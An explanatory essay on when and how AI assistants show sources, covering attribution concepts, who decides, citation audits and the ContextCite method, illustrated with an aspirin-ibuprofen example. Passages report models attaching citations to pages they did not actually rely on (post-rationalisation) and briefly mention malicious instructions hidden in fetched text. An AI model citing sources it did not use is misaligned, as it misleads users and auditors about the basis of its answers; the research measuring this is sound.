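# Who should decide when an AI system must show its sources

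## What does it mean for an AI system to show its sources?

Source attribution means telling a reader which document, dataset or person a claim rests on. Scholars do it with footnotes, and journalists by naming the people they spoke to. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do it some of the time, usually with links inside or below an answer. Nobody has settled when they must do it or who should decide.

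Showing sources is difficult partly because of how AI assistants work. A large language model, the program behind an assistant, learns by adjusting billions of numerical values (its parameters) until it predicts text well across a huge collection of documents. It does not look anything up in those documents afterwards, as the licensing non-profit Creative Commons explains in *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026), so it can state a fact correctly with no record of where the fact came from. Many assistants now also use retrieval, which means they fetch web pages or a user's own files when asked a question and write the answer from those. An assistant can easily link to a page it fetched, but a single answer often mixes fetched material with things the model learned in training and conclusions it drew from both.

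### An example with two medicines

Suppose a user takes a low-dose aspirin at eight every morning to prevent a second heart attack. The user now has a sore back and asks an assistant whether it is safe to take ibuprofen as well. The assistant searches the web and fetches the FDA's *Concomitant Use of Ibuprofen and Aspirin* (2006), a paper for health professionals from the US medicines regulator. Its answer contains four claims:

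- The heart claim is that ibuprofen can weaken the protection that daily aspirin gives the heart. It comes from the FDA paper.
- The timing claim is that the user can avoid this by taking ibuprofen at least 30 minutes after the aspirin, or at least 8 hours before it. It also comes from the FDA paper.
- The ulcer claim is that taking both drugs raises the risk of a stomach ulcer. The model learned this in training.
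- The lunch claim is that a tablet at lunchtime will not interfere with the aspirin. No document contains this sentence. The model inferred it from the timing claim and the user's eight o'clock dose.

The case is invented, but questions like it are common. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (KFF, 2026), a poll by a US health policy organisation, found that 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in which nearly all of those who used chatbots for health found the information helpful.

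The FDA's timing advice covers only aspirin without an enteric coating, a layer that delays absorption. For coated aspirin, the agency found too little data to make a recommendation, and it cites a study in which ibuprofen interfered with coated aspirin even when people took the ibuprofen 2, 7 and 12 hours after the aspirin. If the user's tablets are coated, the lunch claim may be wrong. The answer doesn't mention this, but the user can find it by opening the FDA paper.

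### Four meanings of "showing sources"

In the strictest sense, showing sources means citing evidence for a claim, as when the timing claim links to the passage that supports it. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this by splitting an answer into separate statements and giving each its own set of citations, where each citation is a passage from some body of text. The lunch claim fits this scheme badly because no passage contains it. The best an assistant could do is cite the passage on timing and explain the reasoning. Separately, researchers who have measured whether the links assistants supply support their claims find frequent errors.

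A looser practice is to list the documents the system consulted. According to the documentation of xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, a developer can switch off the citations inside the text, which may leave only a list of sources the system encountered during its search, none tied to a particular sentence. A system can also open many documents that it doesn't cite. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) found that Sonar, a model from the AI search company Perplexity, visited about ten relevant pages per query and cited three or four. A consulted page may also disagree with the answer. If the assistant had also opened Patient.info's *Can I take Aspirin and Ibuprofen together?*, a list of documents consulted would include a page that advises people on daily low-dose aspirin to avoid ibuprofen.

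Disclosing training data concerns the model as a whole. Creative Commons' *Attribution in the Age of AI* distinguishes what made a model capable of producing its outputs from which sources it used for a particular one. A developer might truthfully publish that its model learned from crawled websites and licensed books, but this would not help the aspirin user find out where the ulcer claim came from. People who want the sources for an answer sometimes get a description of the training data instead. *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2023) reproduces a conversation in Hebrew about the effects of drinking too little water, in which ChatGPT could not point to its sources and instead described itself in general terms as a model trained on websites, books and articles.

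Finally, an AI-origin label is a notice or hidden mark showing that AI made or altered some content. The EU's AI Act requires such labels in certain cases. Creative Commons treats them as a related but separate question from crediting sources, and the aspirin example shows why, since a label on that answer would be accurate whether the timing claim was sound or dangerous.

Researchers make similar distinctions when they write about provenance, the recorded history of a piece of content. *PaperTrail* (2026), which presents a tool for checking answers about scholarly papers, cites a survey by Pang and colleagues that divides provenance into the levels of model authorship, model structure, training data and external data. Model authorship corresponds roughly to the AI-origin label, and external data to the pages an assistant fetches.

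### Supporting and contributing sources

A supporting source backs a claim, whether or not the model used it. A contributing source caused the model to make the claim.

The distinction goes back to *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023), which pointed out that two research fields were using the word "attribution" for different things. In the paper's test, a source supports a claim if it contains the claim word for word or in a fair paraphrase, or if the claim follows logically from it. The test does not involve the model, so the same sources would support the same sentence if a different model had written it.

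Worledge and colleagues test whether a document contributed to a model's answer by asking how the answer would change if the model were trained again without the document. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If the model trained without a certain document would answer "at least 3,000 kilometres", the document contributed to the original answer. If it would answer "3,475,000 metres", the document did not contribute, because the meaning is the same. Retraining a large model for every document is too expensive, so researchers estimate the effect. Worledge and colleagues' formal definition covers only training documents, but the same logic works for a fetched page, which one can withhold before asking the question again.

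In the medicines example, a source can support a claim even if it contributed little or nothing to the model's answer. The Mayo Clinic's *Can you take aspirin if you regularly take ibuprofen* supports the ulcer claim, since it tells patients that the risk of ulcers "goes up a lot" when they combine the drugs, but the model may never have encountered that page. The same fact appears in many places, and Creative Commons gives this repetition as a reason why it is hard to tell which document influenced an output. The FDA paper supports the heart claim, but the FDA published it in 2006, and a model trained on web text has very likely absorbed the finding already. The model might have made the heart claim even if it had fetched nothing, in which case the paper contributed little to it. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues,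 2026) leaves open whether a source should get the same credit when the model already knew what it contained.

When a system finds its source also matters. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey, separates systems that preserve the link from a fetched document to the answer from systems that write the answer first and then search for something to justify it. A page found in that later search can support a claim, but it cannot have caused the claim unless the model was also trained on it. Tools that search the training data need similar care. *DataDignity* (2026), which ranks candidate source documents for a model's output, warns that a high rank is evidence that a document supports the output but does not establish that the document caused it.

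### What attribution is for

*Data Citation for Large Language Models* (Silvello, 2026) lists three functions of citation in scholarship: verification, credit, and provenance, or tracing where information came from. It argues that work on AI systems has dealt almost entirely with verification. For the question of who should decide, tracing matters mainly because it lets someone answer for a claim. Showing sources can therefore let readers check claims, credit authors, and make someone answerable, but a display that serves one of these purposes can be nearly useless for another.

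To check an answer, a reader only needs a source that supports it. Shaier and colleagues say explicitly that they care whether a citation backs the answer, "even if the cited source should not actually" have been the reason for it. A link from the ulcer claim to the Mayo Clinic page would help the aspirin user, and a line about coated tablets right beside the lunch claim would help even more.

A display designed for credit would also name the researchers whose work the FDA paper draws on, since the paper is largely a review. For the finding that ibuprofen interferes with aspirin, it cites a 2001 article by Catella-Lawson and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and for the timing it relies on single-dose trials that had not been published. Silvello describes schemes that pass credit back along such chains. These names don't help a person with a sore back decide whether to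 take ibuprofen at lunch, but credit matters to the researchers, and some licences make it a condition of reuse.

Answerability usually becomes urgent only after something has gone wrong. Worledge and colleagues quote an earlier argument that tracing sources is vital for assigning ethical and legal responsibility for harm. Suppose the user's aspirin was coated and the user then had a second heart attack. An investigator would want to know which pages the assistant had fetched, whether the warning about coated tablets was in the text that reached the model, which version of the model wrote the answer, and what appeared on the screen. A supporting source can mislead the investigator about the cause. For example, the lunch claim might have come from a careless forum post in the training data, with the FDA link attached afterwards. Someone has to keep a record of all this, even though most of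 it doesn't belong in the answer.

### The parts of the decision

So "must it show its sources?" is really several decisions, and different people could take them.

One is whether to show a source at all. Shaier and colleagues propose asking whether the text's origin is already obvious and whether the text states something that should be objectively true. A translation needs no citation because its source is the text the user supplied, but a factual answer from the model's memory does need one. Wührl and colleagues add that common facts such as "grass is green" need no attribution, though they acknowledge that many cases are unclear. All four claims about aspirin need support.

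Someone must also choose which sources to show, and for the aspirin user this choice could change the advice. The FDA paper permits taking ibuprofen with aspirin if the timing is right. Patient.info advises against it for people on daily aspirin, and gives a waiting time for those who must take both. The NHS's *What aspirin is for* lists ibuprofen among the medicines that may not mix well with aspirin and tells readers to inform their doctor. An assistant could honestly link to any of these pages, but each would give the user a different impression. Rules for choosing sources also depend on their purpose. Wührl and colleagues suggest preferring the oldest of several matching sources, so that nobody gains by copying, and drawing lots as a last resort. Preferring the oldest source is a good rule for crediting a novelist, but for drug advice it would favour the page most likely to be out of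 date.

How prominently an AI system shows its sources depends on the design of its interface. According to documentation from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, its search models put citations in the text by default and also return data marking which part of the answer each source was used for. The company that builds the interface can use that data to put a link after each sentence, or hide it behind an icon that few people press.

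The sources a company keeps on record can differ from those its AI system displays. A company could store all ten pages that the system opened but show only two links, or it could show ten links and store nothing. Web pages change, so a saved address may later lead to different text. Worledge and colleagues point out that being able to produce the same sources again later helps people who must justify a decision based on a model's output.

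### Who could decide

In what one can call model-chosen attribution, the model decides for each answer whether to show sources. AWS's *Web Search*, the documentation for a feature of Amazon's cloud service, describes such an arrangement, in which the model searches and adds citations only if it judges that a request needs current information. A model that treated a question about aspirin as settled knowledge would not search, so it would have no page to link to. A model probably doesn't have an interest in this choice the way a company does, but it has tendencies that come from training, and the company that trained it had its own interests.

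In user-chosen attribution, the person asking decides whether the system shows its sources, through a setting or a request. Users want reliable answers, but in the fact-checking case that Wührl and colleagues describe, they also want those answers to be simple and free, while creators want quotations shown and revenue shared. Users also carry much of the risk. Wührl and colleagues note that, as of May 2026, Microsoft's terms for its Copilot assistant still said the product was for entertainment purposes only and rejected responsibility for copyright infringement by people who use its output.

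The provider and the deployer stand between the model and the user. The provider develops the AI system and places it on the market. It trains the model's behaviour and sets the defaults, and it has reasons both for and against showing sources. Creative Commons observes that many developers see disclosing training data as a burden, and the data itself as a source of competitive advantage and legal exposure. But users now expect links, and an assistant without them looks deficient. The deployer uses the system in its own product or work, for instance a pharmacy chain with an assistant on its website. It may want an uncluttered page, but it may also need the protection that sources give. Creative Commons reports that buyers in law, medicine and finance increasingly require an audit trail.

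In mandated attribution, a law, regulator, professional rule or contract determines when an AI system must show its sources, which takes the choice away from the other parties. A regulator is concerned with the public as a whole, including people who would never think to ask for a source. But it has to write rules in advance for millions of answers it will never read.

Publishers and authors also have a stake, though they take no part in the conversation between the reader and the assistant. When the assistant summarises a page well, the publisher may lose a visit even if the summary includes a link, because the reader sees no need to follow it. Google has defended using news in its AI-written search summaries on the grounds that users prefer the experience. According to Wührl and colleagues, publishers replied that this was not Google's decision to make for the people who produce the news.

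Showing sources also affects the people whom answers describe. Shaier and colleagues warn that training data may contain private material, such as patient records, which a model could expose by citing it. Leaving out sources can hurt people too. If a user asked whether patients had ever sued a particular surgeon, the surgeon would care a great deal whether the assistant linked to a court record, but would probably never learn that anyone had asked.

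## How does an assistant decide when to cite, and can it be left to decide?

An assistant that can search the web goes through five steps before a reader sees a link. The model decides whether to search or answer from memory. If it searches, a search system fetches pages. The model writes an answer from those pages and from what it learned in training. Software then attaches citations to parts of the text, and the interface displays or hides them. Any of these steps can leave the reader without a link, and the model controls only some of them.

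### From the question to the link

The model usually makes the first decision about whether to search. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the current documentation for developers building on Claude, the model searches when a request depends on information that is recent, likely to change or missing from its training data, or when someone explicitly asks it to look something up. It answers directly when a request draws on stable knowledge, such as established facts or the fundamentals of science. A deployer can use the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's question, to tell Claude to search more readily or to prefer answering directly. The deployer can also cap the number of searches, and an administrator can switch web search off for a whole organisation.

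The question about aspirin and ibuprofen is a borderline case for searching, since the FDA described the interaction in 2006. If the model answers from memory, the user cannot see that it chose not to search.

If the model searches, the provider's arrangements largely determine what it can find. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six commercial models 2,100 questions about same-day BBC News stories over two weeks in February 2026. Grok 4 cited BBC articles 28.5% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited one and GPT-5 almost never did. The researchers suspect the difference has as much to do with law as with search quality, because the BBC restricts automated copying of its site and some AI companies appear to respect those restrictions more than others.

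Deployers also have some control over retrieval, because Anthropic's tool lets them limit a search to a list of sites or block particular ones. In newer versions, the model also writes and runs a short program that filters the search results before the model reads them. If that program discarded the FDA's paragraph about coated tablets, the model would write its answer without having seen the warning.

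Training and instructions influence how closely the model follows the pages when it writes, but they don't guarantee that it will follow them. Suzgun and colleagues used three language models to classify 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 123 of them, the answering model had found evidence but overridden it with its own reasoning or prior beliefs.

The provider's software handles the citations. They are always on in Claude's web search. The software returns the answer in pieces, and a piece that draws on a search result comes with the page's address, its title and up to 150 characters of the cited text. Deployers decide whether to enable citations for documents they supply, such as a company's own manuals. Once they do, according to Anthropic's *Search results*, Claude cites those documents automatically, using the titles the deployer gave them. In both cases the citations cover only what came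 from a fetched or supplied document. If the model recalled the ulcer claim from training, that sentence would have no citation, and a reader could easily assume that the link on the next sentence covered it.

Whoever runs the interface decides what users finally see, within the limits of the provider's contract terms. A company that owns both the model and the page can even withhold an answer that the model has already written. For *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) ran 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care in April 2025 and examined the code of the results pages. Google showed an AI Overview, an AI-written summary with links that it places above its ordinary results, for 84% of the searches. The code also contained 157 Overviews that users could not see. About 16% of these hidden Overviews had little relevance to the question,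 compared with about 1% of the visible ones, and the hidden ones often contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. Google evidently has some way of screening answers after the model writes them.

### What providers tell their models

Providers also publish general rules for how their models should behave. The best known is the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025). Under the October 2025 version, an assistant discussing a topic on which people hold different views should describe the significant views fairly, "providing citations when appropriate", which leaves the model to work out when that is.

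The same version gives much more guidance on doubt. An assistant that lacks confidence should use a tool to gather more information, hedge its answer, or explain that it cannot answer confidently. It should express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does, and take more care as the stakes rise. OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst, as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

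One of OpenAI's examples concerns the population of Paraguay. In the approved answer, the assistant searches the web and credits the website Worldometer for the figure. In the disapproved answer, it gives a figure from memory and credits the 2022 national census. Both answers name a source, but OpenAI objects to the second because the knowledge is probably out of date. So the rule mainly protects the user from stale or uncertain facts. The example doesn't settle the separate question of whether the user can check a fact when the model's confidence in it is high.

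Another of OpenAI's rules can conflict with citing sources. The model should lean towards treating private files and messages as confidential unless a deployer has marked them as shareable. OpenAI compares the model to a customer-service agent who has studied a training manual and should not reveal its text, or even that it exists. If a pharmacy chain's assistant took its advice on timing from an internal staff handbook, it could pass on the advice but would probably have to leave out the source. Deployers and users may adjust the guidance that mentions citations, but confidentiality is a "root" rule, which ranks higher and can override even the general ban on misleading people by omission.

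OpenAI has revised the document twice in recent months. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. In October the company reorganised the guidance around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency, and dropped most of its detailed style advice, according to the release note reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The October revision also explains how the model should use its judgement in unfamiliar situations. Such guidance probably leaves the model more room to decide about sources than specific rules would.

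### A test for when a claim needs a source

Shaier and colleagues propose two questions that, asked in order, form a more explicit rule. If the source of the text is obvious, no citation is needed. If it isn't, only the objective statements need one.

Under this test, paraphrasing and summarising need no citations, for the same reason that translation needs none. A single passage of conversation or creative writing can contain some statements that need a citation and others that don't. In Shaier and colleagues' example, a story about penguins needs a citation for the claim that they survive harsh Antarctic conditions, but not for the claim that they build nests by telekinesis.

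In the medicines example, all four claims need citations. If the assistant added that lunchtime is the easiest time to remember a tablet, that remark wouldn't need one, because it is subjective. If the user pasted in the leaflet from the aspirin packet and asked for a simpler version, the assistant wouldn't need to cite the leaflet, because the source would be obvious. But if the assistant added its own explanation of what an enteric coating does, it would need to cite a source for that, because the explanation wasn't in the leaflet.

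The test, which Shaier and colleagues published in 2023, has gaps. It classifies summarising as a task with an obvious source, but assistants now routinely summarise pages that they have fetched and the user has never opened, so whether the source is obvious depends on who supplied the text. The test also doesn't account for the stakes or for what everybody already knows. The paper's examples of statements that need a citation include "The current president is not a penguin." An assistant that followed the test strictly would add so many pointless links that the useful ones would be hard to find.

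Even so, the test covers settled facts that are unfamiliar to the person asking, which Claude's search rule misses. The search rule depends on whether the model's knowledge might be out of date or incomplete, while the test depends on whether the reader can tell where a claim came from. Doctors have long known that aspirin and ibuprofen together raise the risk of ulcers, so the search rule gives a model little reason to look it up, but the person with the sore back may never have heard of it and has good reason to want a source. Questions about health, law and money involve many such facts.

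### How much the outcome varies

Suzgun and colleagues found that the share of answers with at least one link ranged from 84.7% for Gemini 3 Pro to 98.3% for Gemini 3 Flash, both made by Google. The researchers had told every model to cite whatever sources it consulted, so these figures measure how well the models followed that instruction, not how often they would have cited without it. The average number of links per answer also varied, from 1.3 for GPT-4o-mini to 4.0 for Gemini 3 Flash.

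Models that cited more often were not reliably more accurate. Gemini 3 Pro cited least often but had the third-best accuracy, while GPT-5 ranked second for citing and fifth for accuracy. With only six models, the weak correlation between citation frequency and accuracy (0.31) could easily be chance. The language of the question also mattered. Answers to questions in Hindi included a link 86% of the time, compared with roughly 94% for questions from the US and Canadian, French-language African and Turkish services.

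Asking the same question twice can also produce different sources. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, sent the same sets of 200 queries about bird feeders, running gear and multivitamins to Perplexity, OpenAI's SearchGPT and Google Gemini, once a day for nine days and also at ten-minute intervals. The cited sites changed from one run to the next, although the pages had mostly stayed the same. In one sample of SearchGPT's answers about running gear, Tom's Guide received about 9.5% of the citations and Runner's World about 6%, but the margins of error overlapped too much to show which site the system cited more. Sielinski works for IQRush, a vendor in this field, and has a commercial interest in such measurements. Still, the basic finding is to be expected, because these systems choose their words partly at random and their searches can return different pages each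 time. If two people ask about aspirin and ibuprofen ten minutes apart, one might get the FDA paper and the other a page that advises against the combination.

Small changes in wording also affect whether Google shows an AI Overview. Hu and colleagues wrote neutral, positive and negative versions of 157 yes-or-no questions, such as "Can infants have juice?", "Is it safe for infants to have juice?" and "Is it unsafe for infants to have juice?" Google showed an AI Overview for about 86% of the neutral versions and 87% of the negative ones, but only 76% of the positive ones. A parent needs the same facts whether they ask if something is safe or unsafe.

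Instructions reduce this variation less than a deployer might hope. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) tested a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union, before Iceland's referendum on resuming membership talks. They asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro the same 287 questions with and without a list of trusted sites to prefer in the prompt. With the list, 21% of the citations went to sites on it, compared with 12% without it.

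Details unrelated to sourcing seemed to matter as much. When the service answered the 287 questions from the open web in its normal configuration, it never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. In the experiment with the trusted list, RÚV received 50 citations with the list and 50 without it. Einarsson and colleagues found only two differences that might explain the change from zero. The experiment collected citations in a structured format instead of reading them out of the finished text, and it took place a few days apart from the normal runs. A deployer who needs firm control would do better with a hard filter, like the one in Anthropic's tool that returns results only from approved sites, than with a preference stated in the prompt.

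### Can the model be left to decide?

One argument for leaving the choice to the model is that it has the whole conversation, whereas someone writing a rule has to guess in advance what people will ask. In another example from the Model Spec, a user writing satire asks for made-up government statistics. The assistant should invent them, so a rule that every statistic needs a source would make no sense there. The model can also take into account that a user has just supplied the document in question or asked for a one-word answer.

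The argument also relies on the model's ability to estimate its own uncertainty, so that it can search only when it is unsure and otherwise spare the reader a pile of links. Einarsson and colleagues found some support for this. In one mode, the Icelandic service could answer only from an archive of approved articles last updated in 2013. Reviewers judged that about half of the answers failed to address the question, and 87% of those failures included a statement that the archive didn't contain enough information. But the model was far from perfectly calibrated, since the same statement appeared in 70% of all answers from the archive, including many that reviewers thought did address the question.

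This kind of gap is fairly easy to detect, however, because the model had the articles and only had to check whether they contained the answer. When the same service searched the open web, it almost always found something on the topic, and it reported a lack of information much less often, in only about 1% of answers. Yet reviewers objected to at least one source in 35% of the web answers they examined. The model showed little sign of detecting weak sources, even though it could detect when it had no relevant material.

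Suzgun and colleagues ran a harder test by changing a fact in the question itself. The models answered 88% to 96% of the accurate questions correctly, but only 19% to 70% of the altered ones. The model best at spotting false premises caught 80% of them, while the most vulnerable accepted the invented fact 64% of the time. This is a realistic problem because people often misremember things. The aspirin user might write, "I know the FDA's timing advice applies to my coated tablets, so is lunchtime all right?" A model that accepts the premise will treat the question as a simple sum about hours that requires no lookup.

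A model's uncertainty is a poor trigger for showing sources. A model can search or hedge when it is uncertain, but when it is wrong and confident it does neither, and those are the answers for which the reader most needs a source. If a model never learned about the exception for coated aspirin, nothing prompts it to check the lunch claim. Better training would make such mistakes rarer, but the remaining ones would still tend to come without a warning or a link.

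Money could also affect the choice. Anthropic charges deployers $10 per thousand searches, plus the cost of processing the retrieved text. It estimates that a question about a single fact takes one to three searches and that a comparison can take ten or more, so search fees range from about one cent to ten cents or more per answer. A deployer that handled a million questions a day with one search each would pay $10,000 a day in search fees. It could reduce both that bill and users' waiting time by telling the model to prefer answering directly. The provider's interest depends on how it sells the product, since it earns a fee when a deployer's assistant searches but generally bears the cost when someone uses its app on a flat monthly subscription.

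None of this proves that any company has trained a model to search less to save money. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. But a user who receives an answer without links cannot tell whether the model judged a source unnecessary or someone set it to search less.

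The model can therefore judge context reasonably well, but it is poor at judging when it might be wrong. It can safely decide that a translation or a piece of satire needs no sources, because the user can see what kind of text it is and can object. For factual claims, citing by default would be safer. Shaier and colleagues suggest a design along these lines, in which the model produces a citation with everything it writes, and software that separates subjective statements from objective ones then removes the unnecessary citations. That software would make mistakes too, but deciding whether a sentence makes a factual claim is easier than deciding whether the claim is true.

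If the default were reversed, an assistant that relies on web search would look for a source even when the model's confidence was high, at least for claims that could affect someone's health, money or legal position. If the search found nothing, the assistant would have to tell the user that the claim came from the model's memory. The aspirin user might then see the FDA's warning about coated tablets, and the search would cost a few cents.

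## Is the source shown the one the answer rests on?

A law that said only "AI assistants must show their sources" would require very little, because companies could comply in very different ways. For the claim that ibuprofen weakens aspirin's protection of the heart, a company could link to a page that merely supports the claim, or it could try to identify what caused the model to make it. An inspector can check a supporting source by reading it, but checking a contributing source requires finding out what the model would have written without it, and often only the company can run that test.

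### Precision and recall

Researchers usually score supporting sources with two fractions:

Citation precision = citations that support their claim ÷ all citations

Citation recall = claims that their citations fully support ÷ all claims that need support

Suppose the answer about aspirin and ibuprofen contained a fifth claim, that ibuprofen relieves back pain, and came with four links.

| Claim | Link | Does the page support the claim? |
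|---|---|---|
| Heart | FDA paper | Yes |
| Timing | FDA paper | Yes |
| Ulcer | Mayo Clinic page | Yes |
| Lunch | FDA paper | No |
| Back pain | None | No page to check |

Three of the four links support their claims, so precision is 75%. Three of the five claims have full support, so recall is 60%.

These figures depend on the grader. A strict grader rejects the link on the lunch claim because the FDA paper contains nothing about lunchtime or about when this user takes aspirin. A lenient one might accept it because noon, four hours after the morning dose, fits the FDA's timing. The same answer would then score 100% for precision and 80% for recall. Either grader might miss that the timing advice leaves out coated aspirin.

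A company can also raise its precision by citing less. If it removed the lunch link, precision would rise from 75% to 100% and recall would stay at 60%. If it kept only the heart link, precision would still be 100%, but recall would fall to 20%. A rule would therefore need to define both measures and set a minimum for each. *ProvenAI* (2026), for example, uses the same terms to compare document titles. Its precision is the share of cited titles that match a list of expected sources, and its recall is the share of expected titles that the answer cites. An answer could score 100% on both even if every link were on the wrong sentence.

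### What audits have found

Early audits found a lot of unsupported text. Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang found in 2023 that only about half of the sentences written by AI search engines were fully supported, according to Abbas, Zia and Windridge's *Cited but Unused* (2026). Suzgun and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which 30% to 50% of the statements in medical answers may have lacked adequate support.

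The error breakdown from Suzgun and colleagues' audit helps explain why models that cited more often were not reliably more accurate. In 581 of the 1,497 wrong answers, the system found nothing relevant enough. In another 490, it found a page on the right topic that gave different details. Only 49 errors came from misreading the correct source.

One question in Hindi was about Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors. The BBC Hindi article behind the question gave 7%, but models answered from English-language maritime reports that gave 10–12%. Such an answer can have perfect precision and recall because the linked page contains the figure. A user who opened the link would find the number there and have no reason to doubt it. However, the researchers treated the BBC article as the standard, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable answers to a slightly different question.

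Outsiders can't always check the links, either. The Gemini models returned redirect addresses that hid the final page from the researchers' software, so the researchers could not analyse Gemini's sources in as much detail as the other models'. Auditing one product also doesn't reveal much about another. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Scoring With the Engine*, put 15 commercial questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity. When two systems' answers to the same question were compared, they had no cited address in common 85% of the time. The sample is small and Tannenbaum's company monitors AI citations commercially, but the difference between the systems is very large.

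### Citations added after the fact

Even perfect precision and recall would not show that the model used the pages it cited. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the page supports the claim, and faithful if the page also helped to cause it. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the technical name for answering from fetched documents.)

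Wallat and colleagues give the example of a question about the capital of Germany. A model that learned the answer in training can write "Berlin", look through the fetched pages for one that agrees, and cite it. The researchers call this post-rationalisation. The citation is correct, and it looks exactly like one from a model that took the answer from the page.

The researchers tested Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer from documents. The model first answered each question using five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then copied a short phrase from the answer, typically two to four word fragments long, to the end of a passage the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked the question again. The added phrase was not evidence for anything, so a careful reader would have ignored it. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage came from a random document,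 and in 57% when it was relevant to the question.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then pasted four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

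As a control, Khan and Bhuyan also counted how often the model cited a passage when they had planted nothing in it. The control mattered in one version of the test, where the answer already cited the chosen passage for a different sentence. The model cited 79% to 90% of these passages after the planting, but it had cited all of them before. In the main version, where the control was zero, citations followed the planted words for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions and for 2.9% on a set based on other web text. Three search agents did no better; other groups had trained them from the same model by rewarding correct final answers, but not for citing the right passage.

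Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more innocent explanation. The planting puts the words of the claim in the cited passage, so a model told to answer from the passages may just be following instructions. The experiment shows that citations can follow wording, but not that the answer came from memory.

Abbas and colleagues tested directly whether a model was answering from memory. They took a date or number that appeared in both the answer and the fetched passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. The model had relied on the passages if it gave the false value, and on what it learned in training if it gave the original. For a question about the Seljuk Empire, the altered passages gave the date 1866. The model correctly wrote that the empire began in 1037, but cited two of the passages that now contradicted it.

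Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims the researchers could classify came from memory. The four larger models attached a citation to at least 89% of these claims, about as often as they did for claims taken from the passages. The share of claims from memory depended on how far the researchers moved the date. It was 4.6% and 8.5% for the two models tested with a shift of two to five years, and 16.3% and 17.6% with a shift of more than a century. Rejecting an absurd date is sensible, so the lower figures are probably the fairer estimate.

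These rates are well below the 57% that Wallat and colleagues reported, partly because the two experiments measure different things. Abbas and colleagues also found that their first attempt had edited the text of the passages but not the titles, so a model could still read the true year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Fixing this cut one model's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%.

All six models are small by current standards, with at most about 15 billion parameters. Among the five from the same family, the larger ones generally relied on memory more often, but that trend may not continue up to the leading commercial systems. More usefully, in about a quarter of its cases the largest model both reported the altered value and warned that the source looked wrong.

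Abbas and colleagues used a program to check whether the cited passages supported the claims. It could not distinguish claims based on the passages from claims the model made from memory, even though the passages contradicted the latter. A careful person would have noticed the wrong date, so the failure in this experiment was a flaw in the program. In ordinary use, however, the cited page and the model's memory usually agree, and then nobody can tell from reading the page which of them produced the claim.

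The same thing can happen in legal work. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) describes answers that cite a real and accurate authority, even though the verdict does not depend on it. A check for invented cases would not catch this problem.

### How ContextCite estimates what a page contributed

The most direct way to find out whether a passage mattered is to take it away. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, turned this idea into a method for ranking the parts of the fetched text by their effect on a statement:

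1. Split the fetched text into parts, usually sentences.
2. Remove about half of them at random and calculate the probability that the model would write the same statement from the rest. Repeat this with other random selections, for example 32 times.
3. Convert each probability *p* into log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which can take any value and so suit a linear model better than numbers confined between 0 and 1.
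4. Fit the model log-odds ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … , where *v*₁ is 1 if the first sentence was present and 0 if it was missing, and so on. The fitting procedure, called LASSO, pushes most of the weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences.
5. Rank the sentences by their weights.

Suppose the model has a 90% probability of writing the timing claim whenever the FDA's sentence on timing is present, and a 10% probability whenever it is missing. The log-odds are about 2.2 and −2.2, so the FDA's sentence gets a weight of about 4.4. An unrelated sentence that doesn't change the probability gets a weight of zero.

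In an example about the weather in Antarctica, the fetched text had 98 sentences, and 32 runs were enough for ContextCite to show that two of those sentences accounted for most of the answer. On three sets of questions and summaries, removing the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest lowered the probability of the answer at least as much as removing those chosen by rival methods. When the researchers hid malicious instructions in the text, ContextCite ranked those instructions as the most influential part more than 95% of the time.

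Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge cases where ContextCite can fail. If three pages all contain the warning about ibuprofen and the heart, removing one of them changes little, so each may get a low score. If the model already learned the warning in training, removing all three may change little. The method can also miss the source of a conclusion that follows from an earlier sentence in the answer. For example, the lunch claim depends on the FDA paper, but it follows from the timing claim, which the model has already written, so ContextCite might find no source for it. With 32 runs, the method takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer, although a company could use it only for disputed answers.

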